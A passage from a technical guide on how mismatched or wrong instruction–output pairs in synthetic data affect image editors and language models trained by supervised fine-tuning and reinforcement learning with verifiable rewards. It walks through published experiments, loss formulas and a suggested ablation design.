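A rewritten instruction can also describe the main change but leave out a side effect. GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M, another dataset with rewritten instructions, scored 8.7 out of 10 when GPT-4o judged whether its edits matched their instructions, slightly above UnicEdit-10M's 8.5. But when Ye and colleagues compared the faces in the original and edited portraits, the average similarity was 0.30 for GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M and 0.89 for UnicEdit-10M. In many of GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M's triplets, the person had become someone else. A student trained on them would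 learn to change faces when asked for other edits, a problem that the instruction-matching score did not reveal.

### Training on right and wrong instructions together

Li and colleagues found that the editor still had trouble with numbers and positions when the instructions were accurate. An editor could produce the same image when asked to add one cat on the left as when asked to add two on the right. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write wrong versions of each instruction, each changing one detail, such as the number, position or object.

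A diffusion editor learns by predicting the noise that the training program has added to the edited image. For each triplet, Li and colleagues made the editor predict this noise twice, once with the right instruction and once with a wrong one. They then added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\{\,d(\epsilon, \epsilon_{\text{right}}) - d(\epsilon, \epsilon_{\text{wrong}}) + m,\; 0\,\}$$

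Here *ε* is the true noise, the other two *ε*s are the predictions, *d* is the squared distance and *m* is a margin, set to 0.005. The term is zero once the right instruction's prediction is closer to the true noise than the wrong instruction's by at least *m*. Until then, training pushes the two predictions apart. Because the instructions differ by only a few words, the editor has to learn what those words mean for the image.

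This makes the accuracy of the "right" instruction more important. If GPT-4o miscounts and writes "two cats" when the image has three, a "wrong" instruction that says "three cats" is actually correct, and training pushes the editor away from it.

*VIBE* applies the same idea to images. For "make the chair wooden", it also generated edits for similar instructions, such as "make the table wooden". Each edited image then served as the preferred answer to its own instruction and as a rejected answer to the others.

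### Whether rewriting improves the trained editor

Instruct-CLIP, SuperEdit and EditCaption each trained image editors on their new instructions. All three report gains, but the comparisons differ in how much changed besides the instructions.

| Project and measure | Without the rewriting | With it | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-CLIP: similarity to a reference edit | 0.671 | 0.803 | Possibly the set of images |
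| SuperEdit: edits that followed the instruction | 41% | 62% | The number and sources of the triplets |
| *EditCaption*: ImgEdit benchmark score | 3.36 | 3.88 | Nothing reported |

*EditCaption* comes closest to a controlled experiment. The team fine-tuned an existing editor, Step1X-Edit, on a million triplets with instructions from the untrained Qwen3-VL-235B, then did the same with instructions from their trained version. The editor's score on the GEdit benchmark rose from 6.44 to 6.58 with the weaker instructions and to 7.16 with the better ones, so most of the benefit of fine-tuning depended on the accuracy of the instructions. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and the team reports one score for each editor, without indicating how much scores would vary between repeated training runs.

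Chen and colleagues fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix with and without new instructions, and with and without an extra loss based on Instruct-CLIP. The original editor scored 0.645. The new loss alone raised this to only 0.671, new instructions alone raised it to 0.782, and both together raised it to 0.803. Most of the gain came with the new instructions, but part of it may come from how the training triplets were selected. Training with new instructions used the 120,000 triplets that had received one, while training without them used the original dataset.

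Chen and colleagues also warn that such similarity scores don't always match people's preferences. In their user study, participants chose the fully trained editor in 30% of comparisons with InstructPix2Pix, chose InstructPix2Pix in 12%, and chose neither in 58%. This result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that the rewriting alone helps.

The SuperEdit comparison is the hardest to interpret. The editor in the "without" column trained on 300,000 original InstructPix2Pix triplets, while the other trained on SuperEdit's 40,000 triplets from three sources, more than a fifth of them checked by people. Better images could explain much of the improvement. Adding the wrong instructions is a cleaner test because it kept the same triplets. It raised the share of edits that followed the instruction from 62% to 67%, and the share that preserved the rest of the image from 75% to 77%. GPT-4o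 both wrote the instructions and judged these results. Fifteen human evaluators also preferred SuperEdit, giving it 3.47 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for InstructPix2Pix and 2.93 for SmartEdit, which has thirteen times as many parameters.

### Repairing the instruction before the edit

*VIBE* checks part of its data earlier, when a mismatch can be repaired without generating a new image. For each photograph, a vision-language model wrote eight instructions. To make the wording more natural, the chain replaced each one with a request chosen at random from the 20 most similar in a collection of real user requests. This can create a mismatch, because a real request may mention something that isn't in the photograph.

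Gemini 3 Flash therefore reworded or discarded any request that didn't suit the photograph before an editing model produced the image. It changed as few words as possible, so the repaired request usually kept the same kind of task. For example, "make the red car blue" might become "make the red van blue". The editing model could still fail afterwards, so a model judge also checked the finished images. The team had fine-tuned that judge on 12,335 rated examples, which raised its correlation with human ratings of instruction-following from 0.44 to 0.64.

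Each photograph had four to eight edits, which the team reused to make more training pairs. An inverted pair swaps the two images and reverses the instruction, so "remove the lamp" becomes a request to add one. The target is then the original photograph, which has no editing artefacts. A composite pair goes from one edited version to another, with an instruction to undo the first edit and make the second. *N* edits of a photograph give *N* ordinary pairs, *N* inverted ones and *N*(*N* − 1) composites, so six edits give 42 training examples.

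Faults multiply in the same way. If one of the six edits is wrong, it appears in one ordinary pair, one inverted pair and ten composites. That is 12 of the 42 triplets (29%), compared with 17% of the ordinary pairs. A developer should therefore remove faulty edits before combining them, and also check the reversed instructions. "Put the lamp back" would be a poor instruction because nothing in the input image shows there was ever a lamp. The *VIBE* team ran its instruction-following filter on the ordinary, inverted and composite triplets in its fine-tuning data.

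Mirroring an image can create a mismatch. *VIBE* flips pictures horizontally to add variety, except when the instruction contains a word such as "left" or concerns text.

### Choosing between dropping, remaking and rewriting

Rewriting every instruction reduces mismatches only if the rewrites are wrong less often than the originals. If a model gets 24% of its rewrites wrong, about the rate for GPT-4o in SuperEdit, the dataset ends up with a 24% mismatch rate. That improves a dataset that started at 40% but harms one that started at 15%. Rewriting instructions only for the triplets that a judge has flagged avoids most of that harm.

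For example, if 30 of 100 triplets are mismatched, and a judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it flags 31 in total. The table assumes that a new edit is as likely to be wrong as the first, and that the chain makes up to five attempts.

| Treatment | Triplets kept | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Rewrite every instruction | 100 | 76 | 24 | 24% |
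| Drop the flagged triplets | 69 | 63 | 6 | 9% |
| Rewrite the flagged instructions | 100 | 87 | 13 | 13% |
| Remake the flagged images | almost 100 | 91 | 9 | 9% |

Dropping mismatched pairs gives clean data but less of it. That matters when more data would still help, as it did for SuperEdit, where doubling the dataset from 20,000 to 40,000 triplets raised the average score from 66.3% to 69.7%. Rewriting keeps every pair but adds the rewriting model's errors. Remaking looks best in this example, though it takes about 45 extra edits. In practice it does worse than in the table because failures aren't independent. For example, an editor that can't swap two objects may fail all five times.

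Repairing pairs can take much less compute than generating new ones. Instruct-CLIP processed 313,010 triplets in about ten hours on two GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours per million. The InstructPix2Pix editor takes roughly nine seconds per image on one GPU, or 2,500 GPU-hours for a million new edits, before any checks. The GPUs were different models, so the ratio of about 40 to 1 is only a rough guide. Rewriting with a large vision-language model would narrow the gap.

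The strongest argument for paying more is that rewriting instructions changes the mix of edits in the dataset. Suppose a tenth of the instructions ask the editor to move an object, and it succeeds in 40% of those cases. When it fails, it makes an easier edit, such as changing a colour, and an accurate rewrite describes that edit instead. Only 4% of the finished dataset then shows an object being moved. Even if every triplet is correct, the student gets less practice at the task its teacher was worst at.

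Missing edits are the easiest case, because the only accurate instruction for two identical images is to change nothing. *VIBE* deliberately includes some triplets like this to teach the model to avoid unneeded changes, but a developer can make them from any photograph, so there is little reason to keep failed edits for this purpose. For the other mismatched pairs, a developer who stores the original instruction beside the rewritten one can count how many requests of each kind remain after rewriting. The developer can then focus new image generation on the kinds that shrank most, using a different editing model if the first one keeps failing.

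## Deciding how much mismatch to accept in supervised fine-tuning

Filters and repairs leave some mismatched pairs in almost any dataset. Removing the rest takes more compute or human work, and usually discards some sound pairs too. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the remaining mismatches affect the student model. In supervised fine-tuning, a fault in a quarter of the pairs can appear in nearly all of the student's answers or leave most of them correct, depending on the kind of fault.

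### What a student learns from a mixture

Take one kind of instruction, and let *η* be its mismatch rate. Write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the distribution of outputs *y* among the sound pairs with instruction *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) for the distribution among the mismatched ones. The training data then follows the mixture

$$m(y \mid x) = (1-\eta)\,p(y \mid x) + \eta\,q(y \mid x)$$

The average loss on these pairs splits into two terms:

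$$-\sum_y m(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

*H*(*m*) is the entropy of the mixture, which depends only on the data. *D*KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution *p*θ is from *m*. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A student that fully minimizes the loss therefore reproduces the mixture, including the faulty outputs in their original proportion.

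If 60% of the training outputs for an arithmetic question are wrong, the effect on the model depends on whether the wrong outputs agree with each other.

| Wrong outputs | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the commonest wrong answer | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over ten values | 40% | 6% | Right |
| Half give one value, the rest are scattered | 40% | 30% | Right |
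| All give one value | 40% | 60% | Wrong |

If a share *c* of the wrong outputs give the same wrong answer, and no other wrong answer is more common, the right answer stays the likeliest as long as

$$\eta < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

The limit is 91% when *c* is a tenth, 67% when it is a half, and 50% when every wrong output is the same. So with greedy decoding, a student model can be more accurate than the data it learned from.

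A student that samples its answers gets 60% of them wrong in every row of the table. Lowering the temperature helps only if the right answer is already the most likely one. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 1. The right answer then has a probability of 82% in the first row and 31% in the last.

The overall mismatch rate of a dataset can hide a fault like the one in the last row. If 4% of all pairs are mismatched, and all of them belong to one kind of task that makes up 5% of the dataset, the mismatch rate for that task is 80%. If the mismatched pairs repeat the same error, the student will usually get this task wrong.

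In practice, student models don't fit the mixture exactly. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned training examples from ten datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested students on them after the training loss had stopped falling. On average, the students still failed on 15.3% of the examples in repeated attempts. The causes included contradictions within the data and conflicts between the data and what the model had learned in pretraining. Conflicts with pretraining may keep a student from learning some false outputs, but they also make it miss some true ones.

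Long outputs complicate this further because the loss is a sum over tokens, and a worked solution with a wrong final answer may consist mostly of sound steps. Even if every final answer in a dataset is wrong, the share of wrong tokens can be much lower than 100%.

### Wrong solutions that still teach

The best-known evidence that wrong outputs can be useful comes from programming. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions to contest problems, each with a long reasoning trace. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three sets drawn from the 445,618 solutions to problems that came with tests: all of the solutions, those that passed the tests, and an equal number that failed. The scores are percentages of test problems solved in a single attempt.

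| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Incorrect solutions gave a better student than correct ones by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, though by only 0.2 on CodeContests.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, so their result doesn't mean that wrong code teaches more than right code. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the teacher solves 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Then 89% of the correct solutions are for easy problems, while 82% of the incorrect ones are for hard problems, so a student trained on the incorrect solutions gets far more practice at hard problems.

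The unfiltered set has a different advantage, since it is almost three times as large as the other two. Scores in this project were still rising when the full dataset reached 736,712 solutions. No two rows of the table therefore isolate the effect of correctness. Even so, with this teacher and student, deleting the failed solutions without replacing them made the student worse.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared training on right and wrong solutions drawn from the same pool of problems. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems; 22,222 had the right final answer and 25,778 had a wrong one. On mathematics tests, student models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones. The table gives average scores on three tests outside mathematics, covering general reasoning, science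 and programming.

| Student | Before training | Trained on right solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

The two sets of solutions still differ in problem difficulty, because most of the right solutions come from problems that Qwen3-4B usually solves. The set of wrong solutions was also 16% larger. Both differences may have helped the students that learned from wrong solutions, so the errors could be more harmful than these scores indicate.

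Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the training problems before training and 34.6% after training only on wrong solutions to them. Training on correct solutions instead raised the figure only slightly more, to 36.4%. A student that simply copied the final answers from the wrong solutions would have scored zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mainly learned to reason in steps, using knowledge they already had. This fits the point about tokens, since a solution with one mistake still contains many examples of how to break up a problem and carry a calculation forward.

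Adding wrong solutions to the training data helped less as the number of correct ones grew. Fine-tuned on 512 correct solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests, and adding 2,560 wrong solutions raised this to 26.4%. The larger set had six times as many examples, so this experiment compares adding wrong solutions with adding nothing, and adding more correct solutions might have helped even more.

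### Checks that made little difference

Removing wrong outputs doesn't always help, even when the dataset stays the same size. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Spider, a dataset of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. Llama 3.1 70B wrote queries to train Llama 2 7B, and the team used the known correct answers to remove the wrong ones. Training on verified data brought no significant gain over training on unverified data, whether the two sets were the same size or the verified set was smaller because of the filtering.

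Adding data had a much larger effect. With 1,000 original questions, increasing the number of unverified queries from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the student's accuracy from 46% to 63%.

Several things could explain why filtering did not help. The teacher found no correct query for about 10% of the questions, so the filter removed them entirely, and losing them may have cancelled a small benefit. A wrong query may also be nearly right, with a single wrong column or a missing condition. The teacher scored 77% on Spider's test questions, so most of its training queries were probably correct, and filtering such data helps less than filtering a dataset that is half wrong.

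In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) measured how filtering training data affects a model's success with one attempt and with many. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write five deliberately different solutions to each programming problem, then trained the same model either on all the solutions or only on those that passed the tests. Pass@*k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. The table shows how much filtering changed pass@*k* on new problems, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

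| Benchmark | Solutions kept | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | +1.1 (0.2 to 2.0) | +0.1 (−1.7 to 1.9) |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | +2.0 (0.1 to 4.1) | −0.6 (−2.4 to 1.0) |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | +1.6 (0.1 to 3.2) | +3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) |

Filtering made single attempts slightly more reliable on all three benchmarks. It clearly improved the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts only on DS-1000, where 72% of the solutions had failed. A plausible reason, based on the mixture formula, is that wrong outputs in the training data reduce the share of right samples, but someone who can test a hundred samples will often still find a right one.

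Fithian and colleagues point out that the filter also reduced the amount of data, the number of problems covered and the number of training updates, because they didn't replace the discarded solutions. They trained only one student per version, and the intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

### Evidence of harm

Keeping the questions the same and changing only the answers measures the harm directly. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. Most were multiple-choice, and for these ChatGPT wrote one explanation of the right answer and another defending a randomly chosen wrong one. Replacing true outputs with false ones then produced datasets of equal size and difficulty with any chosen share of false outputs. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA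 2. MMLU, a knowledge test, has four options per question.

| False outputs | Average over 16 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

When a quarter of the outputs were false, fine-tuning no longer improved the model, and the scores fell faster as the share of false outputs rose. The collapse on MMLU between 75% and 100% false outputs fits the mixture formula. If the false answers to a four-option question are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the right option remains the most likely until 75% of the outputs are false.

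Random guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so a score of 19.7% suggests that the student used some knowledge of the right option to avoid it. It also gave false answers to very easy questions. It chose the Sun as the planet on which humans live and an engineer as the person to visit when ill, and it explained both choices. The older LLaMA 1 ended at 26.5%, close to chance. Cho describes the LLaMA 2 result as learning to lie. The scores suggest that the model learned to avoid right answers, but they don't show that it intended to deceive.

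Further training on clean data restored most of the lost performance, but the student still performed worse than one trained only on clean data. Removing false outputs before training is therefore more effective than adding a clean stage afterward.

The effect may not be the same size in ordinary synthetic data. ChatGPT wrote these false explanations on request, to defend answers chosen at random. A teacher model that tries to solve the problem and fails will usually produce more useful training data.

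Das and colleagues also planted errors in half of the examples in each of three 10,000-example datasets. A program replaced "True" with "False" and swapped numbers for random ones, while GPT-4 rewrote longer outputs to make them wrong. They trained Llama 2 on the results, with three random samples per dataset, and tested it on 1,000 questions from FLAN 2021, a collection made by people. Llama 2 scored lower after training on the corrupted version of Super-NaturalInstructions than after training on the original.

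A mismatch rate of one half is especially damaging for true/false tasks. If a random half of the labels are reversed, each label is as likely to be wrong as right, so the data contains no information about which answer to give. When the answers are numbers, the random replacements differ from each other, so the right answer should still be the most likely one. A single score for the whole dataset combines these two cases. The scores also measured similarity to a reference text, which only roughly indicates whether an answer is right.

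The form of a fault can matter more than its frequency. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, trained 23 models with at most 4 billion parameters on 11,265 pairs, of which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% had a planted fault. They used four faults:

- **Reversed characters.** At a rate of 25%, nearly all the students' answers followed the reversed pattern. Accuracy was close to zero, even though the researchers turned the text back before scoring it.
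- **Reversed words.** The pattern again took over at 25%, with accuracy of about 45% after restoring the word order.
- **Answers from other pairs.** Accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero as the rate rose to 100%.
- **Answers that contradict the facts.** The share of answers that followed this pattern levelled off at about 70%.

The results for reversed text contradict the rule that a repeated fault takes over above 50%. The mixture formula predicted that a quarter of answers would be reversed with sampling and none with greedy decoding. The rule may fail here because reversal is the same simple operation for every instruction, so a student model can learn it from a few thousand examples and apply it everywhere. The gradual decline with answers from other pairs is closer to the formula's prediction for sampled answers. Developers should therefore use rules to remove all malformed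 outputs.

Larger models in this study were more likely to learn the false or irrelevant answers, just as LLaMA 2 was more sensitive than LLaMA 1. A stronger student model is therefore not necessarily safer to train on mismatched data.

In an earlier study, *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2024) planted similar faults in the training data of four models with 1 to 2.7 billion parameters, and found that later clean training largely removed the effects. Phi-2, the largest model, resisted contradictory answers and reversed characters, which the researchers attribute to its carefully chosen pretraining data. The smallest, Olmo, picked up new patterns quickly. Cho's finding of incomplete recovery is compatible with these results, because Cho compared the retrained model with one that had never seen false data, on a much wider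 range of tests.

### What the instruction contributes

A mismatch can also come from the instruction, as when a good output is paired with the wrong request. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested how much a student needs the instruction. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written pairs, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions. In one version they replaced each instruction with the same number of random tokens, and in another they left it empty. The outputs stayed the same. The table shows average scores on questions from MixEval, a mixture of existing tests.

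| Student | Type of question | Real instructions | Random tokens | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Multiple choice | 54.5 | 56.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Free answer | 58.3 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Multiple choice | 60.7 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Free answer | 61.6 | 48.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | Free answer | 80.9 | 63.1 | 66.2 |

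For the two smaller models, multiple-choice scores barely depended on the instructions. Free-form answers got worse in every case, and the largest model lost the most, up to 17.8 points. Some of the tests are small, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

If the instruction is empty, the student can learn only the overall distribution of outputs, *p*(*y*), which includes the tone, length and layout of a good reply but not which reply suits which request. The base model already learned much of that matching in pretraining. This explains why the students could still answer many questions, and why a multiple-choice test alone could make a dataset with useless instructions look sound.

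The wording of the instruction matters less than its content. Duan and colleagues made another version in which they replaced the instructions with strings that look like gibberish to people but that language models can turn back into the original request. Across both types of question, students trained on these strings scored within about one point of those trained on the real instructions. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) added noise to between 25% and 100% of the instructions in a dataset and found signs that this can help a model handle badly worded requests. A spelling mistake or a missing word is therefore a poor reason to discard a pair if the meaning is still clear.

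A wrong instruction seems to do more harm than a missing one. In the 2025 experiments by Scaria and colleagues, accuracy fell to zero when every instruction was paired with the answer to a different one. A possible explanation is that shuffled pairs teach the student to give unrelated replies to real questions, which empty instructions don't do. The two experiments used different models and amounts of data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

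### Why the results differ

Much of the evidence for accepting mismatch comes from long reasoning traces. A failed attempt by DeepSeek-R1 may contain thousands of useful tokens before the mistake, while a wrong label or a short wrong program contains far less that a model can learn from. That may be one reason verification helped so much in the puzzle experiment by Haluptzok and colleagues, where the outputs were short programs.

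A trace can reach the right answer and still not be useful for training. When a teacher can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this method while keeping the model, problems and correctness filter the same. Training on reasoning written towards a known answer sharply lowered the student's accuracy, although every trace passed the filter. Using this method on problems that a filter has left without traces may do more harm than leaving those problems out.

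Problem difficulty explains another part of the disagreement. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning traces with the 421 of them that had correct answers. Filtering had mostly removed long traces on hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also found that unfiltered data produced better student models than correct traces alone. However, it cites an experiment by Lippmann and Yang in which training on traces with wrong answers improved the base model, but less than training on their counterparts with correct answers.

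The number of problems may matter less than how hard they are. Yu and colleagues got almost the same results from 500 mathematics problems with 128 attempts each as from 16,000 problems with four attempts each, using only correct solutions. If that also holds for code, the loss of hard problems explains the *OpenCodeReasoning* result better than the loss of variety does. In Cho's data, by contrast, the questions were the same at every level of falsity, and false outputs did clear harm.

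A teacher's strength can matter more than whether its outputs are correct. In the puzzle experiment, unverified solutions from Codex were about as useful as the student's own verified ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces from a stronger model can be better training data than correct traces written by people, even when the model's final answers are wrong. It attributes this partly to the model's text being closer to what the student would write. The same mismatch rate can therefore be acceptable in one teacher's outputs and harmful in another's.

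Finally, the choice of test can change the conclusion. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 192 tokens per answer, untuned models often ran out of space before reaching a result, while fine-tuned models gave short answers that fit. With 768 tokens, the untuned models' scores rose so much that fine-tuning appeared to lower scores instead of raising them. The same problem can arise when comparing two student models if one learned from longer outputs than the other.

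### Running a small ablation

Since the acceptable rate depends on the task, the teacher and the student, a developer has to measure it. A useful experiment compares students that trained on the same instructions, the same number of times, with different shares of wrong outputs:

1. Choose several thousand instructions from the kinds of task that matter most, and have the teacher answer each one many times.
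2. Sort the outputs into right and wrong by running them, by comparing them with trusted answers, or by hand.
3. Keep the instructions that have at least two right outputs and one wrong one.
4. Build three datasets with two outputs per instruction. In one dataset, both outputs are always right. In another, one of the two is always wrong, which gives a mismatch rate of 50%. In the remaining dataset, one output is wrong for half of the instructions, for a rate of 25%.
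5. Train several students on each dataset, with different random seeds but the same number of updates.
6. Test them on new tasks with trusted answers, and report each kind of task separately.

With 2,000 instructions left after the third step, each dataset has 4,000 pairs. All three datasets contain the same instructions equally often, so neither size nor difficulty can explain a difference between the students. Output length still can, so it helps to choose right and wrong outputs of similar length. The wrong outputs should be ones the teacher produced, because planted random errors would vary too much to show the effect of mistakes that the teacher makes repeatedly.

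The test should include both greedy and sampled answers, because repeated errors affect them differently. The token limit should be high enough for every student model to finish its answers. Wrong data can also change a model's behaviour outside the subject of that data, which these scores don't measure.

A small test can detect only large effects. If two students each answer about 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 18,000 questions, or fewer if the developer compares the students question by question. The experiment therefore uses mismatch rates of 25% and 50%, even if the rate in the real dataset is 10%.

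Developers then have to estimate the effect at 10% from the effects at higher rates. For scattered errors, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the loss is proportional to the mismatch rate. In Cho's experiment, the average score fell by 2.9 points at 50%, which would imply a loss of 1.4 points at 25%. The actual loss was 1.2. For repeated errors, this assumption can be badly wrong, because the model's most likely answer may switch abruptly from right to wrong as the rate rises.

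If the student in the ablation loses four points at a mismatch rate of 50%, the straight line gives a loss of 0.8 points at 10%. A filter that cuts the rate from 10% to 3% would recover about 0.6 points. If the filter also throws away half of the pairs, the smaller training set may lower the score by more than that. In the Spider experiment, the student trained on 5,000 queries scored 2.2 points lower than the one trained on 10,000. The developer could generate replacements for the discarded pairs, especially the hard ones, or skip the filter and accept the scattered errors.

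The experiment leaves out instructions that the teacher never answers correctly, and a filter removes all of these. The developer should therefore also train one student on the whole unfiltered dataset and another on everything that passes the filter. If the student trained on unfiltered data does better, even though wrong outputs did harm in the matched comparison, the filter is probably removing too many hard problems or too much data. Using a better teacher for those problems is then more promising than making the filter stricter.

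## Deciding how much mismatch to accept in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a student copies the teacher's output, including its mistakes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student writes its own responses, and a program rewards those that match the answer the chain stored for that question. If the stored answer is wrong, the program penalises correct responses and rewards the student for making the same mistake as the teacher.

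### From a stored answer to a reward

The Alpaca pair with the wrong mean is a simple example. The stored answer is 6.4 and the right answer is 6.8. During training, the student writes a group of responses to the question, and a program called a verifier extracts the final answer from each. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, then compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

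$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose six of eight responses give 6.8, one gives 6.4 and one gives 7.

| Response | Advantage if the stored answer is 6.8 | Advantage if the stored answer is 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 (six responses) | +0.58 | −0.38 |
| 6.4 (one response) | −1.73 | +2.65 |
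| 7 (one response) | −1.73 | −0.38 |

When the stored answer is wrong, training discourages all six correct responses. It also encourages the error strongly, because the formula gives a reward more weight when few responses in the group earn it.

If no response gives 6.4, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the student learns nothing from the question. Supervised fine-tuning would raise the probability of 6.4 whether or not any response gave it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong stored answer active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. Inactive errors still waste training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, some with stored answers that the model was unlikely ever to write. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5 when 10% of the answers were of this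 kind and 36.1 when half were, compared with 24.8 before training.

Reinforcement learning also treats repeated errors differently from supervised fine-tuning. A student that fully fits its data in supervised fine-tuning reproduces the mixture of right and wrong outputs, but reinforcement learning favours whatever gets the most reward. If a question always comes with the same wrong answer, the student gets the most reward by always giving that answer. Active errors are probably most common when the teacher and student belong to the same model family.

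### False positives and false negatives

A reward can also be wrong when the stored answer is right. A verifier may fail to recognise 5.657 as a decimal form of 4√2, or a weak set of tests may pass a faulty program. Better matching or better tests can fix these faults, but not a wrong stored answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe all such faults with two rates. The false-negative rate, δFN, is the share of correct responses that earn no reward. The false-positive rate, δFP, is the share of incorrect responses that earn one. Together they give Youden's *J*, the same quantity that describes how well a model judge separates sound pairs from faulty ones:

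$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}}$$

Let *p* be the probability that the student answers a question incorrectly. In the simplest version of the theory, training with GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where α is the step size and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, errors become rarer. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is below zero, errors take over.

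For example, suppose a student answers a question 100 times and is right 20 times.

| | δFP = 40%, δFN = 20% | δFP = 60%, δFN = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| *J* | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Correct responses that earn a reward | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Incorrect responses that earn a reward | 32 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Average advantage of a correct response | +0.64 | −0.16 |
| Average advantage of an incorrect response | −0.16 | +0.04 |
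| Effect of training | Improvement | Decline |

In the first case, two-thirds of the rewards go to incorrect responses, but the student still improves because a correct response is more likely than an incorrect one to earn a reward.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while randomly reversing some of the verifier's verdicts. The table shows the share of new problems the student solved in one attempt, averaged over five runs.

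| δFP | δFN | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The paper's title refers to a stronger prediction, that noise with a positive *J* changes the rate of learning but not the final result. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the students with noisy rewards were still two to six points behind when training stopped.

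False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. In the formula, this difference comes from σ. For a question that the student gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.44 in the row with only false positives and 0.19 in the row with only false negatives, so learning starts less than half as fast with only false positives.

### Fixed errors in the answer key

The experiment reversed verdicts separately for each response, whereas a wrong stored answer misjudges every correct response to its question. Suppose a share *η* of stored answers are wrong, the verifier makes no mistakes, and a student's incorrect response matches a wrong stored answer with probability *c*. If the student is equally accurate on all questions, the false-negative rate is *η*, the false-positive rate is *ηc*, and

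$$J = 1 - \eta(1 + c)$$

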